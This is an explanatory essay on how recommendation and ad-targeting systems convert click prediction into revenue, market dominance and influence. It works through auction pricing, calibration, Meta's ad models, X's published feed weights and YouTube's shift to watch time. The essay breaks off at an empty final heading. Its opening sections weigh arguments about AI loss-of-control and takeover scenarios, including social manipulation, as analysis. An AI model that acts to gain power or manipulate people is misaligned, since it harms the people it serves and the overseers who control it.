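# How recommendation and ad-targeting systems turned prediction into power, and who holds that power

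## The claim being tested, and what counts as power

A recommender system is software that predicts what each user will do and uses those predictions to choose and order the items they see, such as videos, posts, films or products. Ad targeting uses predictions of how each person will respond to choose which advertisements to show them. The two usually run together. When someone opens Instagram, one program picks the posts and another picks the advertisements that appear between them. Google, Meta (which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp) and the video app TikTok all depend on both.

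The software takes a pool of candidate items, estimates the chance that a given person will click each one, watch it or buy something, and ranks the items by those estimates. The estimates come from far more records of past behaviour than any human editor could read. Engagement is measured user activity, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. The click-through rate, or CTR, is the share of showings of an item that lead to a click, so a video shown 1,000 times and clicked 30 times has a CTR of 3 per cent. A conversion is the action an advertiser wants after someone sees or clicks an ad, such as a purchase or an app installation. The objective is the quantity the system maximises. The people who run the system choose it, and they might pick clicks, minutes watched or a weighted mixture.

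Recommendation and ad-targeting systems are narrow AI, meaning software that does only one kind of task. A program that ranks videos cannot draft a contract or plan a product launch. The advantage these systems have over people is largely scale. A good bookseller may guess a regular customer's taste very well, but can't do it for billions of people many times a day, taking a fraction of a second each time.

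Programs that play board games are narrow AI too, and the best are indisputably better than people. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, puts the best chess engines above 3600 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their wins and losses. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. By the standard Elo formula, a player 718 points behind can expect fewer than two points from a hundred games, counting a draw as half a point. The comparison is loose because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, won 100 games to nil against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol (Mind Matters, 2021).

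Software that predicts clicks underlies some of the most valuable companies in history, while no chess engine has acquired money, followers or office by playing well. This contrast is relevant to a dispute about where AI is heading, because one side relies on chess engines as evidence.

### The optimist argument

In short, the optimist argument is that AI's superhuman skill in particular domains has not given it real-world power, so greater skill need not do so either. Its proponents state it more carefully, and the difference matters for recommender systems.

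In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman question the "loss of control" scenario, in which a powerful AI pursues its own aims and overpowers humanity. They expect AI to surpass people in many technical and creative fields, including marketing and hacking, and they accept for the sake of argument that someone will build a system far superior to all humans across many domains. But they argue that loss of control also requires that some powerful AI has long-term goals, and that in several key domains only AI with long-term goals is powerful. They mostly doubt the second condition, because people will have AI tools of their own. They therefore compare an AI that has long-term goals with humans who use AI that has only short-term goals. In their example of two rival firms, one has a human chief executive and AI engineers, and the other is staffed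 entirely by AI. They doubt that the second firm would have a decisive edge.

In their usage, a goal is short-term if it ends in a product that someone can judge on its own merits. Examples are winning a chess game, designing a bridge, and choosing the mix of stocks that will return most next week. Devising a strategy to maximise a company's market value over the next decade is not a short-term goal, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out.

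Barak and Edelman think superior intellect counts for less over longer periods, mainly because of how forecasting works. Sophisticated weather models beat simple ones by a wide margin over a few days, but the margin shrinks as the horizon lengthens, until the best model does no better than a rule of thumb. They think business and politics behave the same way, because so many people who are hard to predict affect one another. They also cite data on Swedish men who sat the army's entrance tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7 on the cognitive score and doctors 7.4, yet the executives earned about three times as much. If quick processing of information were the key to leadership, one would expect leaders to come from the top tenth of a per cent. The inference is suggestive, but it is based on differences within the ordinary human range, and applying it to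 a machine outside that range is a large extrapolation.

Another reason concerns training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out sequences of actions and receives a reward at the end. If each step has a probability *p* of leading into a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward after *H* steps is (1 − *p*)^*H*, which falls exponentially as *H* grows. With *p* at 1 per cent, about 37 attempts in 100 get through a hundred steps, and about 4 in 100,000 get through a thousand. The problem is milder in games, because the legal moves are few and a program can return to an earlier position and try again, whereas a company cannot replay last year. This argument is somewhat weaker now that AI laboratories use reinforcement learning well beyond games, but by the same arithmetic, tasks that return a result quickly are still easier to train on.

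Predicting a click closely fits Barak and Edelman's definition of a short-term task, although recommender systems are not among their examples. The click comes within seconds or not at all, and the grading is automatic. They also find strong evidence that AI helps with low-level decisions once somebody has set the high-level strategy. A feed works this way, with managers choosing the objective and software pursuing it millions of times an hour. Barak and Edelman expect the vast majority of AI's power to come from short-term systems, so a click predictor that made its owners enormously rich would be consistent with their argument. It would contradict only the short form of that argument, which infers that the skill produced no power because the machine gained none.

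Barak and Edelman's argument is more vulnerable on persuasion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had listed social manipulation among the abilities that might let an AI dominate people. Barak and Edelman are sceptical, and remark that anybody who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone knows how little an advantage in intelligence can help. If feeds and targeted advertisements turned out to steer what people believe and how they vote, that remark would look hasty.

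Narayanan's talk *AI as Normal Technology*, based on a 2025 essay with Sayash Kapoor, draws on the history of how technologies spread. The essay distinguishes a system's capability, or how well it performs a task, from its power, or how far it can alter the world around it. The talk gives reasons to expect a gap between the two. A new method has to become a product, people have to adopt the product, and organisations, laws and habits have to adapt, as factories did when electricity arrived. Each stage can happen only so fast. An AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but forecasters now project decades of growth for the profession.

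Narayanan also argues that chess is a poor guide because "most tasks aren't like chess". Human chess players are limited by computation, which machines have in abundance. In writing, the limits are intrinsic to the task, and in medical research they come from missing knowledge, so extra computation helps less. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist whom Mind Matters quotes, likewise calls games very unusual. Chess and Go differ from everyday life in that both players can always see all the pieces.

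Click prediction doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. Nobody can observe everything that affects a click, and people behave inconsistently. But the platform records every outcome, the task repeats constantly, and the company that builds a better predictor also owns the app, so it can release improvements to its users without waiting for a hospital or a law firm to reorganise. Several of Narayanan's speed limits therefore hardly apply. That makes these systems a harder test for the optimists than radiology, where those limits are the main constraint.

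Narayanan partly anticipates this case in the talk, telling the audience to worry about unchecked capitalism rather than superintelligence and objecting that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate corporate and government power. Neither pair of optimists, then, denies that AI can make somebody powerful. Their claim is that skill alone doesn't put the machine in charge, and whether that reply is good enough depends on what one means by power.

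### Four things called power

People who say that the algorithm is powerful may have any of four things in mind, and each can have a different holder.

Revenue is the easiest to count. Meta (2026) reported $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 26 per cent on a year earlier. Of that, $63.06 billion came from advertising on apps that averaged 3.64 billion daily users in September (Xinhua, *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct*, 2026). That is roughly $17 per daily user for the quarter, or 19 cents a day. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is larger and less dependent on advertising. *YouTube ad revenue grows, but slows, during Alphabet's Q3* (Keys, 2026) puts its advertising revenue for the same quarter at $82.01 billion: $63.35 billion from Search and Google's other properties, $11.21 billion from YouTube, and $7.46 billion from ads that Google places on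 partner sites.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Meta | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $64.6 billion | $127.6 billion |
| Advertising revenue | $63.06 billion | $82.01 billion |
| Advertising as a share of the total | 98% | 64% |
| Growth in advertising revenue over a year | 26% | 10.6% |

Together the two companies took $145 billion from advertisers in one quarter. That figure is the size of the business that uses the predictions, not the value of the predictions themselves. Advertising revenue can grow because a company sells more advertisements or clicks, or because it charges more for each. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found in Google's quarterly filing that paid clicks on Search and the other properties rose 8 per cent and the average price of a click rose 4 per cent, which together produce that division's 12 per cent growth. People were also searching more,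 and Cobb (2026), in *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*, reports the fastest growth in queries for five years. At Meta the number of advertisements shown rose 10 per cent and the average price rose 14 per cent. Better targeting can raise prices, since advertisers will pay more to reach likely buyers, but so can a strong economy or a rush of new advertisers. Meta credited its AI work with raising engagement and revenue but did not give a separate figure for its contribution, as EconoTimes (2026) points out in *Meta Ad Revenue Growth Outpaces Alphabet’s Google Search & Other at 26%*.

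Market dominance differs from income. A dominant firm can raise its prices or worsen its terms without losing many customers, because they have no better alternative. Accurate prediction may help a firm become dominant, but so can being the default, the option a user gets without choosing, such as the search engine preset in a browser. Network effects can also help, by making a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. Capital and accumulated data also keep rivals out. US courts have examined the dominance of both Google and Meta, and the explanation need not be the same for both. The company normally holds this power, though a phone maker that controls a valuable default can demand a share of the proceeds.

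It is much harder to name who holds influence over opinions and votes. It could be the platform, if its managers adjust the ranking to favour a cause. It could be a campaign that buys targeted advertisements, a government that pressures the company, or the people whose posts the ranking promotes. It could also be nobody, because a system that maximises time spent might shift political attitudes as a by-product, without anyone intending or even noticing the shift.

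The last of the four is the ability to decide what the system does, which includes choosing its objective, changing the ranking and switching it off. Managers do this day to day, and whoever controls the shareholders' votes can replace them. Regulators, courts and legislators can limit the choices of both. Meta's recent accounts show how separate this power can be from a share of the profits. The company plans to create a class of publicly listed shares without votes in January 2027, which, as Xinhua reports, would preserve the existing voting structure. Buyers of those shares will own part of what the predictions earn but have no say over what the software predicts or for whom. In the same quarter, Meta's profit was substantially reduced by a $9.89 billion charge for a settlement over teenagers' mental health with US state attorneys general, who own none of the company.

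The software has no claim on the revenue and no shareholder vote, and other people set its objective. The optimists therefore start with an advantage on the first and last of the four meanings of power, at least when the question is whether the machine itself has power. Dominance and political influence are less clear, because prediction could contribute a lot to either without the software having any formal rights. For those two, it helps to know how much smaller the power would have been if the predictions had been worse and everything else (the defaults, the audience, the data, the capital) had stayed the same.

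## How a predicted click becomes advertising revenue

The advertising auction suits that comparison because the prediction enters it as a number. One can change that number, keep the advertisers and audience the same, and calculate the effect on revenue.

A platform would like to be paid each time it shows an ad, while advertisers would rather pay only when somebody buys. Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz's *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (2007) describes charging per click as a middle ground. But a high bid for a click earns the platform nothing if nobody clicks. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, explained the solution in a passage quoted in eWeek's *Google's Varian on Search Ad Auction Quality Scores*: advertisers bid for clicks, and the search engine values each ad at "bid per click times the expected number of clicks". The predicted click rate thus converts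 an advertiser's bid into an estimate of what the platform can expect to earn each time it shows the ad.

### One auction, step by step

The auction starts when someone types a search or opens an app. On a search engine, the query narrows the set of eligible ads. A travel agent who has bid on the word "Hawaii", for example, can have an ad appear whenever someone searches for it. On Facebook or Instagram there is usually no query, so software has to pick a manageable set of candidates from all the ads that advertisers are willing to show that person. This step, called retrieval, has to be quick and fairly rough because the platform can't run its most accurate model on every ad before the page loads.

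A slower but more accurate model then estimates the chance that this person will click each remaining ad. If the advertiser wants conversions, it also estimates the chance that a click will lead to one. If a sale is worth $50 to a shop, the chance of a click is 2 per cent, and the chance that a click leads to a sale is 5 per cent, the shop is in effect offering 5 cents to show the ad once.

Position complicates the estimate because people click the top ad more often, whatever it is. Varian (2005), in *Position Auctions*, treats an ad's observed click rate as the product of an ad effect and a slot effect. Google handled this by estimating the click rate each ad would have in first position, which makes the estimates comparable across ads.

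The platform now multiplies each bid by the predicted rate and ranks the ads by the result. The winner does not pay its full bid. Varian's later paper, *Online Ad Auctions* (2009), gives the rule: an advertiser pays the minimum necessary to retain its position. If the winner's predicted rate is *p*₁, and the runner-up bids *b*₂ with a predicted rate of *p*₂, the winner stays ahead as long as its price times *p*₁ is at least *b*₂ times *p*₂. The lowest such price is

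price per click = (*b*₂ × *p*₂) / *p*₁

When there are too few bidders to fill the slots, the last one pays a reserve price, a minimum the platform sets. At Google in 2006, it was 5 cents.

Advertisers therefore pay less per click for an ad that people are more likely to click. Google (2008) told advertisers that an ad of twice the quality tends to get about twice the clicks, and that the advertiser pays half as much for each. On those figures, Google earns about the same from either ad, and the discount gives advertisers a reason to write ads that people want to click. Google's quality score was at first the estimated click rate, but it later included other factors, such as the relevance of the ad's text and the quality of the page it links to.

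This formula describes the search auctions. Facebook built its auction on a different rule, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, under which each winner pays the value that the other bidders lose because it takes part. With only one slot for sale, the two rules give the same price.

### What a wrong prediction costs

Suppose three advertisers compete for one slot. A bids $4 a click and has a click rate of 1 per cent, B bids $2 with a rate of 3 per cent, and C bids $1 with a rate of 2 per cent.

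| How the platform ranks the ads | Winner | Price per click | Clicks per 1,000 showings | Revenue per 1,000 showings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By bid alone | A | $2.00 | 10 | $20 |
| By bid times the correct rate | B | $1.33 | 30 | $40 |
| By bid times rate, with B wrongly put at 1% | A | $2.00 | 10 | $20 |
| By bid times rate, with B wrongly put at 6% | B | $0.67 | 30 | $20 |

If the platform ranks ads by bid alone, A wins and pays B's bid of $2 per click. If it multiplies each bid by the ad's click rate, B is worth 6 cents a showing, A 4 cents and C 2 cents. B then wins and pays $1.33 per click, which is A's 4 cents divided by B's click rate of 3 per cent. The price per click falls by a third, but B's ad gets three times as many clicks as A's, so revenue doubles.

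If the model wrongly gives B a rate of 1 per cent, B falls to 2 cents a showing, level with C. A takes the slot again and revenue drops back to $20. Overestimating B's rate loses just as much revenue here. If the model puts B at 6 per cent, the right ad still wins, but the formula divides by twice the true rate, so B pays half what it should.

If each bid equals what a click is worth to the advertiser, A's ten clicks are worth $40 and B's thirty are worth $60, so choosing B creates another $20 of value. The platform gets all of it, because the winner comes out $20 ahead whether it is A or B.

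Other bids and rates would give a different split, and ranking by predicted rate does not always raise revenue. If the click rates of A and B were swapped, A would have both the highest bid and the most clickable ad, and would win under either rule. When ads are ranked by bid alone, A pays $2 for each of thirty clicks, or $60. When they are ranked by bid times rate, A pays only 67 cents a click, or $20. Ranking by bid times rate reliably gives the slot to the ad with the highest expected value, but it raises the platform's revenue only if the highest bidders' ads are often not the ones people click.

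All of this assumes fixed bids, but in practice advertisers would adjust them. In the original example, A could win the slot back by bidding more than $6, or it could write a better ad. When several slots are for sale, advertisers also have reason to bid less than a click is worth to them. Edelman and colleagues describe two slots that get 200 and 199 clicks an hour. An advertiser who values a click at $10 makes $1,200 an hour by bidding $10 against rivals who bid $4 and $2. If it bids $3 instead, it gets the second slot, loses one click an hour, pays $2 a click and makes $1,592. So a platform can't work out how much it will earn with a better model just by rerunning yesterday's bids.

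### Overture, Google and Yahoo

From 1994, websites mostly sold advertising by the thousand showings, under contracts negotiated one at a time for at least a few thousand dollars a month. In 1997 GoTo, which later became Overture and then part of Yahoo, began to auction keywords. Advertisers bid a price per click, the highest bidder got the top link, and each paid what it had bid. Overture needed no model of the user because much of the targeting in search comes from the query itself. People who search for "Hawaii" have already disclosed an interest in it.

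Google's AdWords Select, launched in February 2002, multiplied bids by estimated click rates and charged each advertiser just enough to beat the next one down. The payment rule was valuable even without the predictions, because Overture's auction was unstable. Suppose there are two slots, with 200 and 100 clicks an hour, and three advertisers who value a click at $10, $4 and $2. To beat the third, the second bids $2.01. The first then bids $2.02, the second answers with $2.03, and the bids keep rising. If the first advertiser has software that outbids the others immediately and they can only respond once a day, Edelman and colleagues calculate that the search engine collects at most $2.02 a click, or about $606 an hour. Under Google's payment rule and honest bids, the first advertiser pays $4 a click and the second pays $2, for a total of $1,000 an hour, which is 65 per cent more even with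 no click prediction.

Overture copied the payment rule but kept ranking ads by bid alone. Yahoo was still doing so in mid-2006 and added click rates to its ranking in February 2007. For several years, two large companies sold much the same product under the same pricing principle, but only one used predicted clicks to rank ads.

Evidence on the difference in revenue is fairly thin. In 2005 Google took in $6.14 billion, over 98 per cent of it from these auctions. Yahoo took in $5.26 billion, and Edelman and colleagues report a belief that more than half of it, or at least $2.6 billion, came from auctions. On that estimate, Google's auctions earned up to about 2.3 times as much as Yahoo's. But the companies also differed in their numbers of searchers, advertisers and other sites carrying their ads, so the gap doesn't measure the value of click prediction. Yahoo's figure alone is arguably more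 informative, because it suggests that a company with a large audience could earn billions of dollars a year from search ads without using click rates in its ranking at all.

Neither of the standard economic studies measures the gain. Edelman and colleagues assume in their main analysis that all ads are equally clickable, which removes the difference between the two companies' rules. Varian tested whether prices at Google fit the theory. He took 2,425 auctions from one day, each with at least five ads, and calculated how far he would have to alter the ads' quality scores for every advertiser to be content with its position. The average change was 5.8 per cent, which he considers small. For one keyword, he estimated that a click was worth around a dollar to the advertisers, who were paying around 50 cents. All the data came from Google, so the test can't show what Google would have earned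 under Yahoo's rule. Yahoo's decision to switch is some evidence that its managers expected to gain, but it doesn't show how much.

### From past clicks to learned models

At first, Google's quality score came from each ad's own record of clicks. That works well for an ad with a long history but badly for a new one. An ad with a true click rate of 1 per cent has a 37 per cent chance of getting no clicks in its first hundred showings. To estimate a new ad's click rate more accurately, a model has to use evidence from other ads, users and searches.

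For years, ad systems usually predicted clicks with logistic regression. The model breaks each showing of an ad into features, such as a word in the query, a word in the ad or the type of phone, and gives each feature a weight. It adds up the weights to get a score *s*, then converts that to a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)). A score of −4.6 gives a click rate of 1 per cent. Adding a feature with a weight of 1.1 raises the score to −3.5 and the rate to about 3 per cent. After each showing, the system compares its prediction with what the person did and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan et al., 2013) describes Google's version, which had to handle billions of possible features, only a few hundred of which applied to any one showing. Much of the engineering went into keeping most of the weights at exactly zero so that the model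 would fit in memory.

Logistic regression adds features up, so it misses combinations unless an engineer thinks of them. A sports ad might do well with young users and well in the evening, but especially well with young users in the evening. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (He et al., 2014) describes using boosted decision trees to find such combinations. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in one of several boxes, and boosting builds many small trees in turn, each correcting the errors of those before it. Facebook used the box reached in each tree as a new feature in a logistic regression. Together, the two methods beat either one alone by more than 3 per cent on a standard measure of prediction error. The paper also reports that having the right information mattered most, above all how the user had behaved and how the ad had performed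 in the past.

By 2019 Facebook had moved to neural networks. Its Deep Learning Recommendation Model, or DLRM, gives every user, page and ad an embedding, a list of numbers learned from data. Things that attract similar behaviour end up with similar lists. The model multiplies the lists in pairs to measure how well they match, then passes the results through further layers to get the probability of a click. An engineer no longer has to specify that a certain sort of user likes a certain sort of shoe, because the embeddings capture that match.

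### Calibration

A model can rank ads in the right order and still get their click rates wrong. In a calibrated model, the predicted rates match the actual ones, so when it predicts a 2 per cent chance of a click, people click about 2 times in 100. Most uses of a ranking model don't require calibration, but an ad auction does because it uses the predicted rates to set prices.

If a model doubles every predicted click rate, the errors cancel in the price formula because the winner's rate and the runner-up's are both twice what they should be. The harm comes from errors that vary between ads, like the mistaken estimates for B. Uniform errors also matter, however, if advertisers pay each time their ad is shown and ask the platform to bid for them according to the sales it expects. A model that doubles every predicted conversion rate would then double all the bids, and the winner would pay about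 twice as much as it should for each sale. The platform would earn more until advertisers compared their bills with their sales.

The auction makes calibration harder. Ads whose click rates the model overestimates are more likely to win, so a model that is right on average across all candidate ads will overestimate the winners' click rates.

Training can distort the rates too. Clicks are rare, and engineers often save computing time by discarding most of the showings that nobody clicked. If the true rate is 1 per cent and they keep a tenth of the unclicked showings, the rate in the training data is about 9.2 per cent, and the model learns that figure. To correct the estimate, He and colleagues give the formula *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/*w*), where *p* is the model's estimate and *w* is the fraction of unclicked showings kept. With *p* at 9.2 per cent and *w* at one tenth, the formula gives 1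 per cent.

### Meta's current models

Meta has since built much larger systems for the same basic task. Andromeda handles retrieval and the first rough ranking. Lattice is a shared design that lets one large model learn from many placements and advertiser goals together. Since 2023 it has allowed Meta to eliminate about 100 separate models by merging them, according to PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge*. GEM, a large model for ranking ads, learns from the sequence of a person's actions. In the second quarter of 2026 Meta added what it calls the Generative Recommender, which uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to predict the best ad for a person without scoring every possible ad separately.

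The gains below for 2025 come from PPC Land's report. Those for 2026 come from Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026).

| Quarter | Change | Gain that Meta reported |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | Lattice extended to ads for apps | Nearly 3% more conversions for those ads |
| Q3 2025 | Trial of a new ranking model | Over 2% more conversions on Instagram |
| Q3 2025 | Improvements to Andromeda | 14% higher "ads quality" on Facebook |
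| Q2 2026 | Pilots using language models to understand users' preferences | 1% more conversions in apps, on Instagram |
| Q2 2026 | New models of users' interests, combined with GEM | 8.3% more ad clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook |

If both figures in the last row refer to the same showings, conversions per click rose by nearly 7 per cent, so the models were finding more people who would buy, as well as more who would click. But Meta was addressing investors and did not explain the baseline or test behind the result, which also combines the effects of several changes. The rows cover different apps and goals, so their figures should not be added together. A recorded conversion also does not prove that the ad caused the sale, since some of those people would have bought anyway.

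How much revenue Meta gains from extra conversions depends on how advertisers respond. If they keep paying the same amount per sale, 15.7 per cent more sales means about 15.7 per cent more revenue. If they have a fixed monthly budget, they get more sales for the same money, and Meta earns nothing extra until they spend more. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) reports that advertisers who took recommendations from Meta's AI business assistant got nearly 5 per cent more conversions at the same cost per conversion, and raised their spending by 9 per cent compared with similar businesses that did not. That fits the idea that better results attract bigger budgets, although firms already planning to expand may also have been more willing to take the advice.

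Meta's accounts give a rough upper limit on the revenue that better ad prediction added by raising prices. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta's advertising revenue rose 27 per cent to $59.4 billion, as the number of ads shown rose 14 per cent and the average price per ad rose 12 per cent. Meta attributed the higher price to better ad performance, a stronger economy and exchange rates, partly offset by growth in markets where ads sell for less. Even if better prediction accounted for the whole price increase, more than half of the revenue growth would still have come from showing more ads. Some of those extra ads also depend on prediction, since recommendations that keep people in a feed longer let Meta show them more ads.

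### Small gains at a large scale

In most auctions, a better model selects the same ad at nearly the same price. If it changes the result in one auction out of twenty and raises revenue by 20 per cent in those, the average gain is 1 per cent. For Meta, 1 per cent of advertising revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $630 million, or $2.5 billion over a year at that rate. Meta does not need new advertisers to get this gain, and the model applies to every auction once engineers release it.

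The computing is expensive. Meta's capital spending in the same quarter was $34.91 billion, which pushed its free cash flow (the cash left over after such spending) to minus $2.12 billion. That spending covers much more than ad models, and Meta doesn't publish a separate figure for them. But the cost of developing a better model doesn't rise in proportion to the revenue it improves. A rival with a hundredth of Meta's advertising revenue would earn $25 million a year from the same 1 per cent improvement, which might not cover the cost of the work.

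## How a feed is ranked to hold attention

A platform has more ad space to sell when people keep scrolling, so it uses another set of predictions to choose the posts between the ads. The models resemble those that predict ad clicks. Advertisers' bids determine what an ad click is worth, but nobody bids for a place among the ordinary posts, so the platform's staff have to decide how much a like, a reply or a minute of viewing should count.

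X, formerly Twitter, has the easiest feed to trace from start to finish. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) describes X as the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation code.

### One refresh, stage by stage

When someone refreshes the For You feed, X loads their recent activity and the list of accounts they follow, then gathers candidate posts. In 2023 users were posting roughly 500 million tweets a day, according to an engineering post quoted in *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm*, so a quick retrieval step has to come first, as it does with ads. The notes to X's May 2026 code describe two main sources of candidates (X, 2026). Thunder, a store of recent posts, supplies posts from accounts the person follows. Phoenix, a model, finds posts from accounts they don't follow. It turns the person's history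 and each post into embeddings, then retrieves the posts whose embeddings most closely match the person's.

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of X's August 2026 code written with the help of AI, puts the initial pool at a few thousand posts. Simple filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen, and anything from accounts they have blocked or muted. For each remaining post, a larger model makes about sixty predictions, such as the chance that this person will like the post, reply to it, copy its link or report it. A formula combines these predictions into one score.

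Several rules then adjust the scores. If one author has several posts in the pool, the highest-scoring post keeps its full score, the next keeps 62.5 per cent and the third 43.75 per cent, down to a minimum of 25 per cent. Posts from strangers keep 75 per cent of their score. Another rule spreads out posts that are too similar, and one post from a little-known author can have its score raised so that somebody sees it.

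X selects the top 50 posts but shows only 35, because a final safety check will remove some for spam, violence or similar problems. The check is stricter for posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow. As JOPR explains, a spam detector tuned to catch nearly all spam also catches innocent posts, and hiding an innocent post matters more if the reader follows its author. Finally, the ad software may reorder the posts so that ads appear only beside suitable posts.

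What the person does next becomes training data, as it does for an ad model. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies commonly feed these examples to the model as they arrive, so a day's scrolling affects the next day's ranking.

### The scoring formula

The score is a weighted sum. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the predicted chances of each action, and *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the weights, then

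score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

In 2023, Twitter published a set of weights for its recommendation algorithm. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the weights after an early revision as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. Suppose the candidate posts include a holiday photograph and a provocative question, and only likes and replies count.

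| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 5% | 0.2% | 0.5 × 0.05 + 13.5 × 0.002 | 0.052 |
| Question | 2% | 1% | 0.5 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.01 | 0.145 |

The person is two and a half times as likely to like the photograph, but the question ranks well ahead because of the weight given to replies. If that weight were below about 1.9, the same predictions would put the photograph first. A more accurate model would improve the estimates of both chances, but X would still have to decide how many likes a reply is worth.

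The people who run these systems often change the weights. In the first version that Twitter released, a reply counted as much as 27 reposts, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* (2023) from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The revision halved that ratio. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Narayanan considered the formula the most important thing in the release. It wasn't in the code, because Twitter stored the weights separately so that staff could adjust them.

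A company may give an action a high weight because the action is rare, not because the company values it. Replies, for example, are much rarer than likes, so they need a larger weight to affect the ranking at all. The weights also apply to predictions about one reader, not to a count of what everyone has done. X published a weight of −234 for reports in 2026, which means that the formula subtracts 234 times the chance that the reader will report the post. Some users misread the weight to mean that one report cancels 468 likes.

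### What X's 2026 code releases changed

In January 2026 X published a rebuilt system. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that it uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from the Grok-1 language model. X's engineers had previously specified many of the signals used in the ranking. The new model learns from the sequence of each person's actions, and X wrote that it had eliminated every hand-engineered feature and most rules of thumb. Quite a few rules remain, including those that lower the scores of posts from strangers and repeated authors.

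The August release was 10 to 15 times larger and added the filters and the current weights, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Social Media Today lists the main ones.

| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting or sharing by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
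| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43 |
| Muting the author | −59 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

With these weights, the photograph scores 0.035 and the question 0.060, so the question still ranks higher, though by less. But a predicted chance of only 3 in 10,000 that the question will be reported would subtract 0.07 from its score and push it below zero.

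X also began to count viewing time, which its 2023 formula apparently did not include. Narayanan approved of leaving it out, since people often stare at things they would never choose to share. The 2026 code adds 0.004 to a post's score for each second of predicted viewing. If the prediction enters the formula in seconds, fifteen seconds add 0.06, as much as the question gets from likes and replies together.

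For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, asked about their values and recorded their feeds with a browser extension. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their stated values, but the posts the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with them. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions, but people often replied to posts they disliked, and the algorithm seemed to learn a lot from those replies. The study was observational, so it can't rule out other reasons for the pattern. Epstein told Stanford University (2026) that platforms use engagement to judge interest because it is easy to measure.

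Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, replied that this was no longer true. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he wrote that X had given the reply prediction a "15x boost" for friends' posts and that this had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude, but he gave no data. The code adds 15 to the usual weight of 5 when two people follow each other, which makes the weight four times as large. If the photograph comes from such a friend and the question from a stranger, the photograph's score rises to 0.065 and the question's falls to 0.045, so the photograph moves to the top without any improvement in X's predictions.

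Outsiders still can't reproduce the feed from these releases. They can't confirm that X runs the published code, as several Slashdot readers objected, and they don't have its users' records. Narayanan points out that two different algorithms trained on the same data behave much more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets. A competitor could copy X's code and still rank posts badly, because the model has to learn from the behaviour of people who use the app.

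### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube's recommendations favoured videos that people were likely to click. This rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, since a click counted even if the viewer left after ten seconds. That year, YouTube began to favour videos that people would watch for longer. Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, wrote in 2021 that views immediately fell by 20 per cent. Managers kept the change because they thought watch time was a better sign of what viewers valued.

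*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes how YouTube built the new objective into its recommendation system. One neural network cut millions of videos to hundreds of candidates, and another ranked them by expected watch time. The ranking network used a form of logistic regression that weighted each click by how long the person then watched and gave each showing without a click a weight of one.

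Suppose YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each. The first gets 60 clicks and averages half a minute of viewing per click, for a total of 30 minutes. The second gets 30 clicks and averages four minutes, for a total of 120. A model that predicts clicks ranks the first video higher. In the weighted model, the odds for the second video are 120 divided by the 970 showings without a click, or 0.124, about four times the odds for the first. Because clicks are rare, these odds are close to the second video's true average of 0.12 minutes watched per showing.

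Watch time is harder to fake than a click, but it is still only an indirect measure of what people value. Someone may watch an infuriating video to the end and regret it, so YouTube later added viewer surveys to its ranking signals.

### Faster training and longer histories

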